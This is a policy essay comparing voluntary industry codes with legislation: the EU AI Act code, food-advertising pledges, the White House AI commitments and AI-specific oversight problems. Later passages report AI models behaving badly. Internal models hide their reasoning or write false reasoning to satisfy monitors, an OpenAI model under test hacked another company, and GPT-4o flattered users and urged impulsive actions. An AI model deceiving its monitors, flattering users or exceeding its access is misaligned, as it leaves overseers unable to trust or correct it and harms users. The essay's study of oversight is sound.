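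By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

An earlier European Commission list from April 2026 had 28 names. By September, eight of those organisations were no longer listed and one had joined. The Commission gave no reason for the changes. None of the eight is a leading AI developer, so this looks quite different from the Network Advertising Initiative's losses.

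Signing the code has a practical benefit. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that, for signatories, it will focus its enforcement of the Act on whether they adhere to the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter and has to prove its compliance some other way. Meta, which refused to sign, therefore still has to comply with the law, whereas a company that refused to sign the White House commitments took on no obligation.

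The arrangement resembles co-regulation, except that the Commission's own AI Office enforces the Act, whereas Ofcom delegated enforcement to an industry body. The AI Office also chairs the taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the code. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

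Employees who know their company skipped a test can report it through the office's confidential whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and followed a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories.

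When a journalist asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). This overstated how much the Commission could enforce. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, or about one for each company that received a request (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Supervision of models released before 2 August 2025 doesn't start until August 2027 (The Star, *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect*, 2025). That delay matters less than it might in other industries, because developers replace their models quickly.

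The Act has also replaced some voluntary promises with legal requirements. The White House commitments left the marking of AI-generated content voluntary, but EU law has required it since August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. In Europe, a chatbot provider must also make sure users know they are talking to an AI, even if the company deletes that rule from its behaviour policy.

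### Congress and the state laws

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. On 23 July 2026, House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), it would create one national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, to avoid different rules in each state. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026).

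A federal law may pre-empt, or override, state laws. Suppose Congress gave developers 30 days to report an incident and a state gave them 15. A uniform national standard would override the state's deadline. ARI would instead make the federal rule a minimum, so developers would still have to report within 15 days. Companies reasonably object to having to satisfy 50 different sets of rules, but a weak national standard that overrode state laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

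No federal statute has yet displaced the state laws. Meanwhile, ARI says the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified. ARI is campaigning for its own alternative, but its objection to unspecified criteria is sound. Developers can't prepare to meet criteria they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether the government blocked a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour.

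### Whether a weak code delays the law or prepares it

Critics of voluntary codes worry that legislators will see a code, assume somebody is dealing with the problem and turn to other things. British history gives this worry some support. The Molony Committee cited the new voluntary scheme when it rejected a statutory regulator, and 26 years passed before the ASA had any legal backing against misleading advertisers. American cigarette companies kept citing their code as an argument against regulation long after they had dismantled its enforcement.

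Even a code that does some good can be harmful on balance if it delays a better law. Suppose a voluntary code would prevent 20% of some harm and a statute would prevent 80%. Without the code, the statute arrives after three years and prevents 80% of the harm in the next seven, or 5.6 years' worth over the decade. If the code delays the statute until the end of the eighth year, the two together prevent only 3.2 years' worth. With these figures, the code does more good than harm only if it delays the statute by less than a year.

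But a code can also give legislators organisations and practices to use. Ofcom could hand over the regulation of broadcast advertising to the ASA in 2004 because the ASA already had staff and procedures, and the government could use the same organisation for the food restrictions. California could require safety frameworks because companies had already shown that this was practical by writing some. If a code brought the statute in the example forward by a year, the total harm prevented would rise to 6.8 years' worth.

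Legislation without a code can also be slow. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but has since postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Each argument is right about some codes, and which one applies seems to depend largely on whether the government has committed itself to a next step. Companies that signed the EU code in 2025 knew that enforcement would begin in August 2026, so they had little to gain by treating the code as a substitute for the law. The UK government similarly advises policymakers to give the industry a clear brief and a realistic deadline, and to explain what will happen if self-regulation fails. The White House set no such deadline in 2023, so companies could wait for the next election. It could have named the commitments it would ask Congress to make compulsory if companies had not met them within a year.

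## How to tell whether conduct changed

Anyone weighing a voluntary code against a law needs to know how much harm the code prevents, but companies usually report how often they kept their promises. Companies can keep their promises and still prevent little harm if the code allows what they were already doing. Researchers have measured both promise-keeping and harm prevented in food advertising to children, so that industry shows how large the gap can be.

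### What the American food pledge changed

In 2006 the American food industry launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. Its members promise either to advertise nothing in media aimed mainly at young children or to advertise only products that meet its nutrition standards. At first each company wrote its own standards. *Protecting Children From Harmful Food Marketing* objected that these allowed high-sugar cereals and drinks with only 10% fruit juice.

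Kellogg, for example, promised to keep each serving of the foods it advertised to children within 200 calories, 12 grams of added sugar and 2 grams of saturated fat. A 30-gram serving of a cereal that is 40% added sugar would meet the sugar limit.

Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015), in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, examined 625 food advertisements from children's television programmes in 2007 and 354 from 2013. WGBH's *Promises, Promises* (2015) reports that they found "complete conformity with company pledges", including Kellogg's. Yet 80.5% of the foods advertised in 2013 were in the poorest nutritional category, compared with 79.4% in 2007. The researchers blamed weak standards and the substantial number of companies that had not joined the self-regulation scheme.

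The initiative's director, Elaine Kolish, told WGBH that the foods in children's advertising were "healthier than ever", and she could be right too. A cereal maker that cuts the sugar in a serving from 15 grams to 12 has improved the product, but the cereal may well stay in the same category. The industry can fairly complain that a study of categories misses such changes, though a parent might reply that the advertised cereal is still very sugary.

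The initiative adopted uniform standards for each type of food in 2013 and tightened them in 2020. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, checked the result on children's television channels in 2021. Of the members' advertisements that children saw, 99.8% were for brands on the initiative's approved list. But the companies mostly advertised the less nutritious foods on it:

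| Type of food | Share of approved foods | Share of members' food advertisements that children saw | Median nutrition score of the advertised products, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | 53% | 2% | 71 |
| Sweet snacks | 15% | 6% | 32 |
| Cereals | 13% | 62% | 46 |
| Savoury snacks | 7% | 9% | 38 |
| Meals | 5% | 20% | 68 |

The median approved food scored 68, but the median food in the advertisements that children saw scored 46. British regulations bar companies from advertising to children any food that scores 62 or less. At least half of these American advertisements would therefore have failed the British test, although almost all of them complied with the pledge.

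The approved list improved. Yogurts and snacks had less sugar in 2020 than in 2017, and members added plain water and milk. A new federal rule on labelling added sugar took effect in January 2020 and may explain part of the improvement. A company can also add 20 yogurts to the list without advertising any of them. Plain water made up 60% of the approved drinks but less than 0.1% of the drink advertisements that children saw.

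The 99.8% figure also has weaknesses as a measure of compliance. The audience data identified brands, not individual products, so Jensen and colleagues assumed that companies advertised only the approved products within each brand. The data also left out restaurants.

### Why industry and independent counts disagree

Industry bodies elsewhere have reported similar success. In 2020 an alliance of global food companies found that its members in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had kept their pledge 100% of the time. *Marketing of Food and Beverages to Children in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* points out that the pledge left out shop displays and sponsorship of children's activities. The pledge also covered only children's programmes, although children watch many others.

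*Junk food advertising to children*, a research summary by the French fruit and vegetable agency Aprifel, says surveys outside the industry have found little or no reduction in children's exposure. It gives two likely reasons why industry reports differ from these surveys. Industry reports cover only the companies that made the pledge, so they miss any increase in advertising by others, and they use the industry's own definitions of a children's programme and an acceptable food.

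Companies can also move their advertising to places the pledge doesn't cover. In the decade to 2016, food advertising during American children's programmes fell by 45%. But children saw 26% more food advertisements in 2016 than in 2007, because other programmes carried more of them. An inspector who checked only children's programmes would have missed this increase. The 26% figure includes advertisements for healthy food, so we can't use it to work out exactly how much more advertising for unhealthy food children saw.

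Boyland, McGale and colleagues (2022) reviewed 44 studies of policies restricting food marketing for the World Health Organization in *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing*. Mandatory rules had more good effects than bad compared with having no rules, while voluntary measures had more bad effects than good. None of the studies declared funding from the food industry.

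However, the evidence behind this is weak. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not average their results, so they counted how many favoured the policies and how many did not. A tiny improvement therefore counts as much as a large one. Of the 33 studies that compared children's exposure under some policy with exposure under none, 13 favoured the policy, 14 went against it and six found no difference. Boyland and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on exposure as very low.

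Only three of the 33 studies found a clear reduction in exposure, and two of those concerned voluntary measures, one in Singapore and one for bubble gum advertising in the United States. Many of the unfavourable studies compared companies that had signed a pledge with those that had not. If the biggest advertisers are the most likely to sign, signatories will show children more unhealthy advertising even if the pledge has reduced it. Only four studies compared mandatory rules with voluntary ones directly, and three of those concerned one law in Quebec.

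### Twenty-two countries at one moment

One of the most striking findings against self-regulation comes from Kelly, Vandevijvere and colleagues (2019), in *Global benchmarking of children's exposure to television advertising of unhealthy foods*. They combined television recordings that researchers had made in 22 countries between 2008 and 2017, and used a WHO standard to decide which foods companies should not advertise to children. For 12 countries they could also identify the five hours of the day when the most children were watching. They then counted the advertisements for unhealthy food in those hours:

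| Country | Rules on food advertising to children | Unhealthy food advertisements per hour on each channel |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, outside Quebec | Industry code | 13.4 |
| Spain | Industry code | 4.5 |
| New Zealand | Industry code | 4.0 |
| Colombia | Industry code | 4.0 |
| Slovenia | Industry code | 3.6 |
| Malaysia | Industry code | 3.5 |
| Australia | Industry code and government rules | 4.9 |
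| South Africa | Industry code and government rules | 3.1 |
| Costa Rica | None | 3.0 |
| Guatemala | None | 2.5 |
| Chile | None until June 2016, just after the recordings | 2.4 |
| Malta | None | 1.7 |

On average, television carried 3.8 unhealthy food advertisements an hour in the countries with only an industry code and 2.6 in the countries with no rules. The gap does not depend on Canada, an extreme case, because every other country with only a code also had a higher rate than every country with no rules.

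Colombia does not belong in the first group, though, because its code began in 2013 and the recordings date from 2012. Without a code, Colombia had as many unhealthy food advertisements as New Zealand had with one, and more than Slovenia or Malaysia. If we move Colombia to the group with no rules, the two groups overlap.

Even a perfect separation would not show that codes cause unhealthy advertising. Countries with a lot of food advertising are more likely to have campaigners who complain about it, and an industry that writes a code in response. Suppose one country had six unhealthy food advertisements an hour, adopted a code and cut them to four, while its neighbour always had two and a half and so never adopted one. Comparing the two today would make the code look harmful, although it had removed a third of the advertisements.

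Kelly and colleagues recognise that one measurement per country cannot show whether a code changed anything. Their comparison is statistically significant, but the test used more than 1,100 observations of television from only 12 countries. Recording more Canadian television would add observations, but not another country that had chosen a code.

The comparison does at least show that unhealthy advertising can be common even where an industry code exists. This is partly because most of these codes apply only when children make up at least 35% of the audience, which is rare. As with the American alcohol industry's 28.4% rule, a popular family programme can be exempt even though it reaches far more children than a programme the code covers.

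The two countries with government rules did not do significantly better than the others. Australia's rules limited persuasive techniques during designated children's programmes but did not restrict which foods companies could advertise. A law can also fail because nobody enforces it. *Food Marketing in Facebook to Thai Children and Youth* (Jaichuen, Vongmongkol and colleagues, 2019) covered the Facebook pages of 30 popular food brands in Thailand for a month. None of the confectionery posts carried the legally required health warning, and the pages also broke the industry's codes.

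### Before and after Chile's law

Chile's law gives a better test because researchers recorded television before and after it came into force. From June 2016 the law banned advertisements for foods high in calories, saturated fat, sugar or salt during programmes that attract children, and banned cartoon characters and similar appeals in any advertisement for those foods. From June 2018 it also banned all television advertising of those foods between 6am and 10pm.

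*Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better* (Dillman Carpentier, Mediano Stoltze and colleagues, 2023) sampled two weeks of television on eight channels in April and May of each year from 2016 to 2019. It applied the law's strictest nutritional limits, which were phased in by 2019, to all four years, so that a change in the definition of unhealthy food could not create a false improvement.

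Before the law, the average child aged four to 12 saw about three advertisements a day for these foods. The number fell by 57% after the first phase and by 73% after the second, to fewer than one a day. Advertisements for these foods between 10pm and midnight also fell by more than half, so advertisers did not simply move them to late evening.

Children's programmes were losing viewers over the same period, so some of the drop in exposure would have happened anyway. But the number of advertisements for these foods, which does not depend on who was watching, fell by 64%, from 1,948 a week to 697. Food advertising as a whole fell by only 15%, so a general slump does not explain the change. The study has no comparison country, however, and does not cover the internet, where companies may have moved some of their advertising.

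In 2019 the eight channels still carried 540 advertisements a week for these foods during the banned hours. Some were legal, because the strictest limits took effect only after the recordings. Even so, Chile's compliance rate would probably be lower than the 99.8% reported for the American pledge. But Chile greatly changed what children saw, and there is little sign that the American pledge did.

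It is harder to show that Chilean children became healthier. *TV advertising and dietary intake in adolescents* found that exposure fell significantly after the first phase, but no evidence that this explained changes in what adolescents ate. According to *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure*, purchases of sugar fell by 10% and of calories by 4%. The law also put warning labels on packets and restricted what schools could sell, so these declines cannot be attributed to the advertising rules alone.

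### Members and non-members in the chemical industry

Another way to test a code is to compare companies that joined with companies in the same industry that did not. American chemical companies created their Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to their poor public reputation, which a deadly chemical accident in 1984 had made much worse. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the programme to test two predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected peer pressure to make environmental improvement normal, while critics expected companies to take advantage of a programme with no explicit penalties.

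The results supported the critics. King and Lenox concluded that companies could act opportunistically despite pressure to conform, even in a powerful industry body, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) traces this opportunism to the damage one company's carelessness can do to the whole industry's reputation, a problem advertisers also have. A polluting company may therefore join a self-regulation program to benefit from the other members' good reputation, or join sincerely and then do less than it promised. Another may stay out and still benefit from the industry's improved reputation.

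If the heaviest polluters are keenest to join, members will look worse than outsiders even if the programme helps, while a programme that does nothing will appear to work if the cleanest companies join. It is therefore better to compare how much each group changed than how much each pollutes, and better still to use outsiders that had been improving at the same rate as members before the programme began.

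The findings may have helped to improve the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits this research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King has an obvious interest in that account, but the features King finds in more successful programmes are plausible: an outside threat to discipline members, an impartial check on compliance (often by a third party), and a forum for changing the rules.

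### Harms to rivals and harms that pay everyone

Self-regulation might work better against some harms than others. Competitors have a reason to complain about a false claim that takes their customers, but not about a practice they all profit from. Every cereal company makes money when children ask for sugary cereal, so a rule banning advertisements for it would reduce all of their sales.

The food evidence fits the second half of this hypothesis. Members wrote nutrition standards that their most heavily advertised products could pass. In a statement published by Medical Xpress (2015), Kunkel and colleagues said that concern for profits "unavoidably" limits stricter reforms by the industry. This is their interpretation, since counting advertisements cannot establish a company's motives, but it is hard to think of a better one. Mahomedy and colleagues also cite research on a voluntary pledge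 in South Africa about marketing to children. Two years after companies signed it, more than half of the audited schools still had sugary drinks available, and nearly a third still carried advertisements for them.

Members have more to lose from restraint when some companies don't join. On American children's channels in 2021, the average child saw about 30 advertisements for sweets from companies outside the initiative and almost none from members. A member that stops advertising a profitable product may simply leave the audience to a company that hasn't joined.

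The first half of the hypothesis has less support. Competitors filed about three quarters of the cases that America's National Advertising Division (NAD) closed in 2025, and most of the Canadian complaints about medicine promotion. These figures show who complains, but not whether misleading advertising became rarer. To find that out, researchers would have to check samples of claims from before and after a code began, as Kunkel and colleagues did with food advertising.

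Differences in the law also make a fair comparison difficult. An American company that ignores NAD over a misleading claim may face the Federal Trade Commission, whereas no federal agency bans advertising sugary cereal to children. If self-regulation does work better against misleading claims, the reason could be this legal backing rather than competitors' anger.

Hidden advertising by influencers helps a little to separate the two explanations. It misleads people, so the law covers it, but many brands profit from it and few lose enough to complain. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority found that 34% of the likely advertisements it checked had no label. The hypothesis predicts this, but the missing labels could also be due to influencers being numerous and hard to monitor.

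A stronger test would compare two kinds of potentially misleading claim under the same code and law. One kind would name a competitor, such as a claim that one detergent cleans better than another. The other would describe a product with a flattering word that the whole industry uses, such as "natural". If auditors found that companies could prove most claims of the first kind but few of the second, rivalry would be the more likely explanation. Until someone runs this test, the hypothesis is a reasonable guess with good evidence on only one side.

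### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made voluntary AI commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

The research team broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to test models became three questions: whether the company tests its models internally, whether outsiders test them, and whether the tests cover all the risks the commitment lists. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the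 rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's text also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.

These scores measure public disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets zero. It may have a good reason to stay silent, because a detailed description could help a thief. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The 17% therefore shows that the public has very little evidence about security, not that 83% of the necessary work is missing.

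A high score can mislead as well. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, the best result for any commitment, but half of them made no models that generate either and could satisfy the indicators without doing anything. The eight that did averaged 83.9%. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. Wang and colleagues knew about this conflict but gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

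Every company reported what its models could do, but probably would have done so without a promise, since describing a product's abilities helps to sell it. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, and only Google and Inflection satisfied the one on empowering trust and safety teams. As with the food pledge, companies most reliably did what was already profitable, so commercial interest may explain some of the pattern.

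The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 44.6%. The first group had signed two months earlier, but both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices probably fitted the commitments better from the start. If so, signing showed which companies were already doing what they promised, and may not have changed their conduct much.

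The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is a more recent scorecard, with evidence up to June 2026. Its top grade was a C+, for Anthropic, but comparing that with OpenAI's 83.3% for 2024 does not show that companies got worse, because the scoring methods differed. Wang and colleagues counted public evidence for 30 fairly modest actions, whereas the institute's experts graded companies on a broader set of indicators, some of them unrelated to the White House commitments. The index also compared old and new versions of safety frameworks, which is good evidence that companies changed their promises but does not show whether they changed how they tested their models.

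### A comparison that could show a promise worked

To find out whether the White House commitments changed companies' conduct, researchers would need the same measurement from before and after July 2023. They would also need that measurement for companies that never signed, such as Mistral and xAI, because the whole industry was changing quickly.

Suppose that signatories had outsiders test 40% of their new models before release in the year before the commitments and 80% in the year after. Suppose also that the share rose from 30% to 60% among companies that did not sign. The increase was 40 percentage points for signatories and 30 for the other companies. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the commitments account for about 10 points of the signatories' increase.

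That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Companies may have signed because they already planned more testing, which would exaggerate the effect of the promise. Companies that didn't sign may have copied those that did to look respectable, which would hide some of the effect. If outside testing spread among the first seven companies soon after they signed in July 2023, among the next eight soon after they signed in September, and at Apple only after it signed in July 2024, the promise would be a much more likely cause than a general trend. Checking this would require precise records of when each company began outside testing, because the first two dates are so close together.

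Researchers could also compare practices within a single company. If OpenAI improved the practices it had promised to improve, but not similar ones outside its commitments, a general increase in its safety budget would be a poor explanation. The company might have moved staff from the other practices to the promised ones, though, so researchers would have to check whether the other practices got worse.

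Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done anyway. The report would be more useful if the company had also recorded, on the day it signed, which tests it already ran, how many people worked on them and how long they took. If it later delayed a release because a promised test was unfinished, the dated records would show that it had given something up to keep the promise.

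The best measure of how well a company secures its model weights would be whether anyone can steal them. Actual thefts are too rare, and too easy to miss, to reveal a trend. But a company could hire a team to try to break in every year under the same conditions and let an outside auditor publish how far the team got. This would show the public whether security had improved without revealing how it works.

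## How AI differs from advertising

An advertisement has to reach the public to work, and a company can usually withdraw one that causes trouble. Both facts made self-regulation easier for advertisers. Self-regulation is mostly harder for AI companies, though it is easier in a few respects.

### Models the public never sees

Every advertising campaign reaches people who might complain, but an AI model can be valuable to its developer before any customer has used it, for instance by writing the company's code or helping to design the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors report on released models but not on models in internal use. Internal versions can also be riskier, because companies often use versions that comply with any request and may let them change experimental code or start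 training runs.

The hidden part of AI development may be growing. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but it is public that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

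A complaints system like the ASA's would miss all of this. New laws in California and New York only partly fill the gap. They require quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither provides for independent verification or defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duty applies.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer report what its internally deployed models can do, how it uses them, what safeguards it applies and who oversees them. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such reports would show an inspector where to look, but someone would still have to check them.

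In AI, even the rules can be secret. The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents about the framework. Anyone can look up the British advertising code, but outsiders can't report breaches of the AI framework because they can't read its rules.

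On the other hand, AI companies keep records that advertisers have no equivalent of. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of controls that work while a model is running, found that Google's cloud service stores prompts and responses for 60 days for some of the most capable models it offers. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though it lets some customers opt out. An auditor with access to such logs could learn much more about a model's behaviour than the ASA can about what viewers took from an advertisement.

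The ASA allows up to 115 working days for some cases, and by then both sets of logs would be gone. An AI adjudicator would therefore need the power to make a company preserve its records as soon as a case opens. The code would also have to require similar logs for internal use and limit how many private conversations an auditor may read.

### Harm that withdrawal can't undo

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake faster than the advertising system usually does. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model had become sycophantic, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). That summer, the average British advertising ruling came 167 days after the advertisement appeared. OpenAI had an advantage in this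 comparison, because it was correcting its own mistake and nobody had to prove a case against it, but the example shows that a quick remedy is possible.

A few days is still a long time when a product has 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT did then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made ChatGPT validate people's doubts and urge impulsive actions. Restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking a medicine because the updated one encouraged it.

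How much a delay in removing a faulty model matters depends on how quickly the model does harm. Suppose a complaints system removes 90% of faulty models one week after release. If each faulty model would otherwise have done the same amount of harm every week for a year, the system prevents about 88% of the harm. If each does all its harm on the first day, for example by helping someone carry out an attack, the system prevents none.

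Checking a model just before release can also be too late. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was still testing hacked another AI company, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*.

An AI code doesn't need the same procedure for every harm. Checking everything in advance could delay many harmless improvements. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. British television advertisements go through checks before broadcast, while most online ones do not. An AI code could similarly leave a chatbot's tone to complaints and quick correction, but require developers to test whether a model helps with weapons before releasing it, and to secure the test environment before those tests begin.

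### A few companies with a lot to gain

An advertising code has to work for thousands of firms, most of which have never dealt with one another, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies could agree on a rule in one meeting. Each AI company also suffers more from its own misconduct. If a scandal damages every firm in an industry equally, the firm responsible bears 0.1% of the damage if it is one of 1,000 advertisers, but 20% if it is one of five AI developers. The AI developer therefore has a stronger reason to behave well and to make sure the other four do too.

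The same five companies could also agree on a standard that suits them and keeps out a sixth. Antitrust law limits this, but a lawsuit may take years, and a new company may not survive that long. Letting business customers help write the standard would be a better protection. Thousands of businesses build products on these models, and they want reliable models but also a choice of suppliers. With these customers involved, developers would find it harder to pass off a barrier to competition as a safety rule.

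Having so few AI companies also makes it harder to learn whether a code works. Researchers could compare chemical companies that joined Responsible Care with many that did not. With only five AI developers, a new chief executive at one could change the group's average conduct more than the code does.

### When caution costs sales

An advertiser that drops a false claim loses some sales but can keep selling the product, whereas an AI developer that holds back a model for six months may have no comparable model to sell while its rivals do.

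When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development, it argued in its policy that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. If they are right, a voluntary code is least reliable when it requires a long delay.

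Smaller sacrifices raise the same difficulty, including watermarking, which puts a hidden signal into AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that the first company to watermark thoroughly risks losing users to competitors that offer unmarked content.

AI developers share an interest in preventing a disaster, because severe regulation would probably follow and would apply to all of them. Whether this is enough to restrain a single company depends on the size of the possible gains and losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of five developers can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early. The early release would raise the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and new laws after a disaster would cost each developer $40 billion.

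| Who decides | Gain from early release | Expected cost of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The one company | $1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| All five together | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The company would release the model early, even though the five companies as a group would be worse off. To deter it, the other four would have to make an early release cost it another $600 million, which is 6,000 times the maximum fine in the 1964 cigarette code, not adjusted for inflation.

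AI companies sometimes accept delays. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These are real sacrifices, but a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally, so it gives up less than it would by pausing development.

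### Rules a model has to learn

An advertiser can have a sentence deleted from an ad, but an AI company can't edit a model's behaviour so directly. OpenAI describes training a model by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines many things, including whether an answer is correct, follows OpenAI's behaviour policy (the Model Spec), and is liked by users.

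The April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the part of the score that had kept flattery in check. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery, so the model broke a rule that OpenAI had written and, as far as anyone can tell, wanted it to follow.

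OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model.

A company's sincerity is therefore weaker evidence about an AI model than about an advertisement. But an adjudicator can judge what the model does without deciding what the company intended, much as the Federal Trade Commission judges the impression an advertisement makes. The adjudicator can also ask whether the company has a test for each rule in its policy, and whether a failed test stops a release. OpenAI would have failed this check on flattery in April 2025, but it has since promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

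A model might also hide a breach, which no advertisement can do. Companies have watched for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Testing the same model more often would not solve that problem.

Some safeguards do not depend on what the model has learned. Separate software can block a dangerous answer, limit what a model may do on a computer, or cut off a customer's access. Ansari notes that such controls can keep working after someone retrains the model to misbehave, as long as that person does not also control the software around it. An AI code should therefore set requirements for these controls as well as for the model.

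### Claims that need an independent certifier

A user can see that a chatbot has flattered them, but not whether the model that answered is the one that passed the safety tests. If a company tests one model and then sells access to a slightly different one, its records may list the two as the same, and an outsider has to rely on what the company tells them.

Ansari examined 20 controls, including usage records, filters and off-switches, and asked how much each could contribute under four kinds of governance. Under industry self-regulation, 12 controls were useful in support and only one was central. That one was letting outsiders read a model's reasoning, which is of limited use if the model can write a false version. Seven controls were central for a national regulator and ten for cloud platforms, which can act on every request that passes through them.

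Three controls were impossible under self-regulation, because each needs an independent body to vouch for it:

- Secure hardware can confirm which model and software produced an answer.
- A mathematical proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights.
- A certificate attached to each answer can link it to the question, the model and the hardware.

All three work a little like a seal on a medicine bottle, which shows that nobody has swapped the contents since the factory closed the bottle. Someone trustworthy still has to have checked what went in. For AI, an independent certifier would have to identify the model that passed the tests, so that others could compare it with the one in use.

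Companies can run many of the other controls themselves, such as limits on how fast a customer can send requests, and outsiders can test some of them. A company's report of its own safety tests falls in between. The evaluation services that Ansari examined produce results that nobody signs or independently confirms, so readers have to trust whoever ran the test. If a regulator or customer will rely on the result, a certifier should repeat the test or at least watch it.

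The certifier also needs a precise standard, as watermarking shows. Nemecek and colleagues made five samples each of text, audio, images and video, then altered them in ordinary ways, such as paraphrasing the text or changing the speed of the audio. They could still detect the watermark in 19 of 20 altered images and videos, but in only one of 20 altered texts and audio clips. The test was small and used stand-ins for some of the companies' commercial systems. Still, a company could truthfully say it watermarks all its content even if half of its watermarks would disappear after a light edit.

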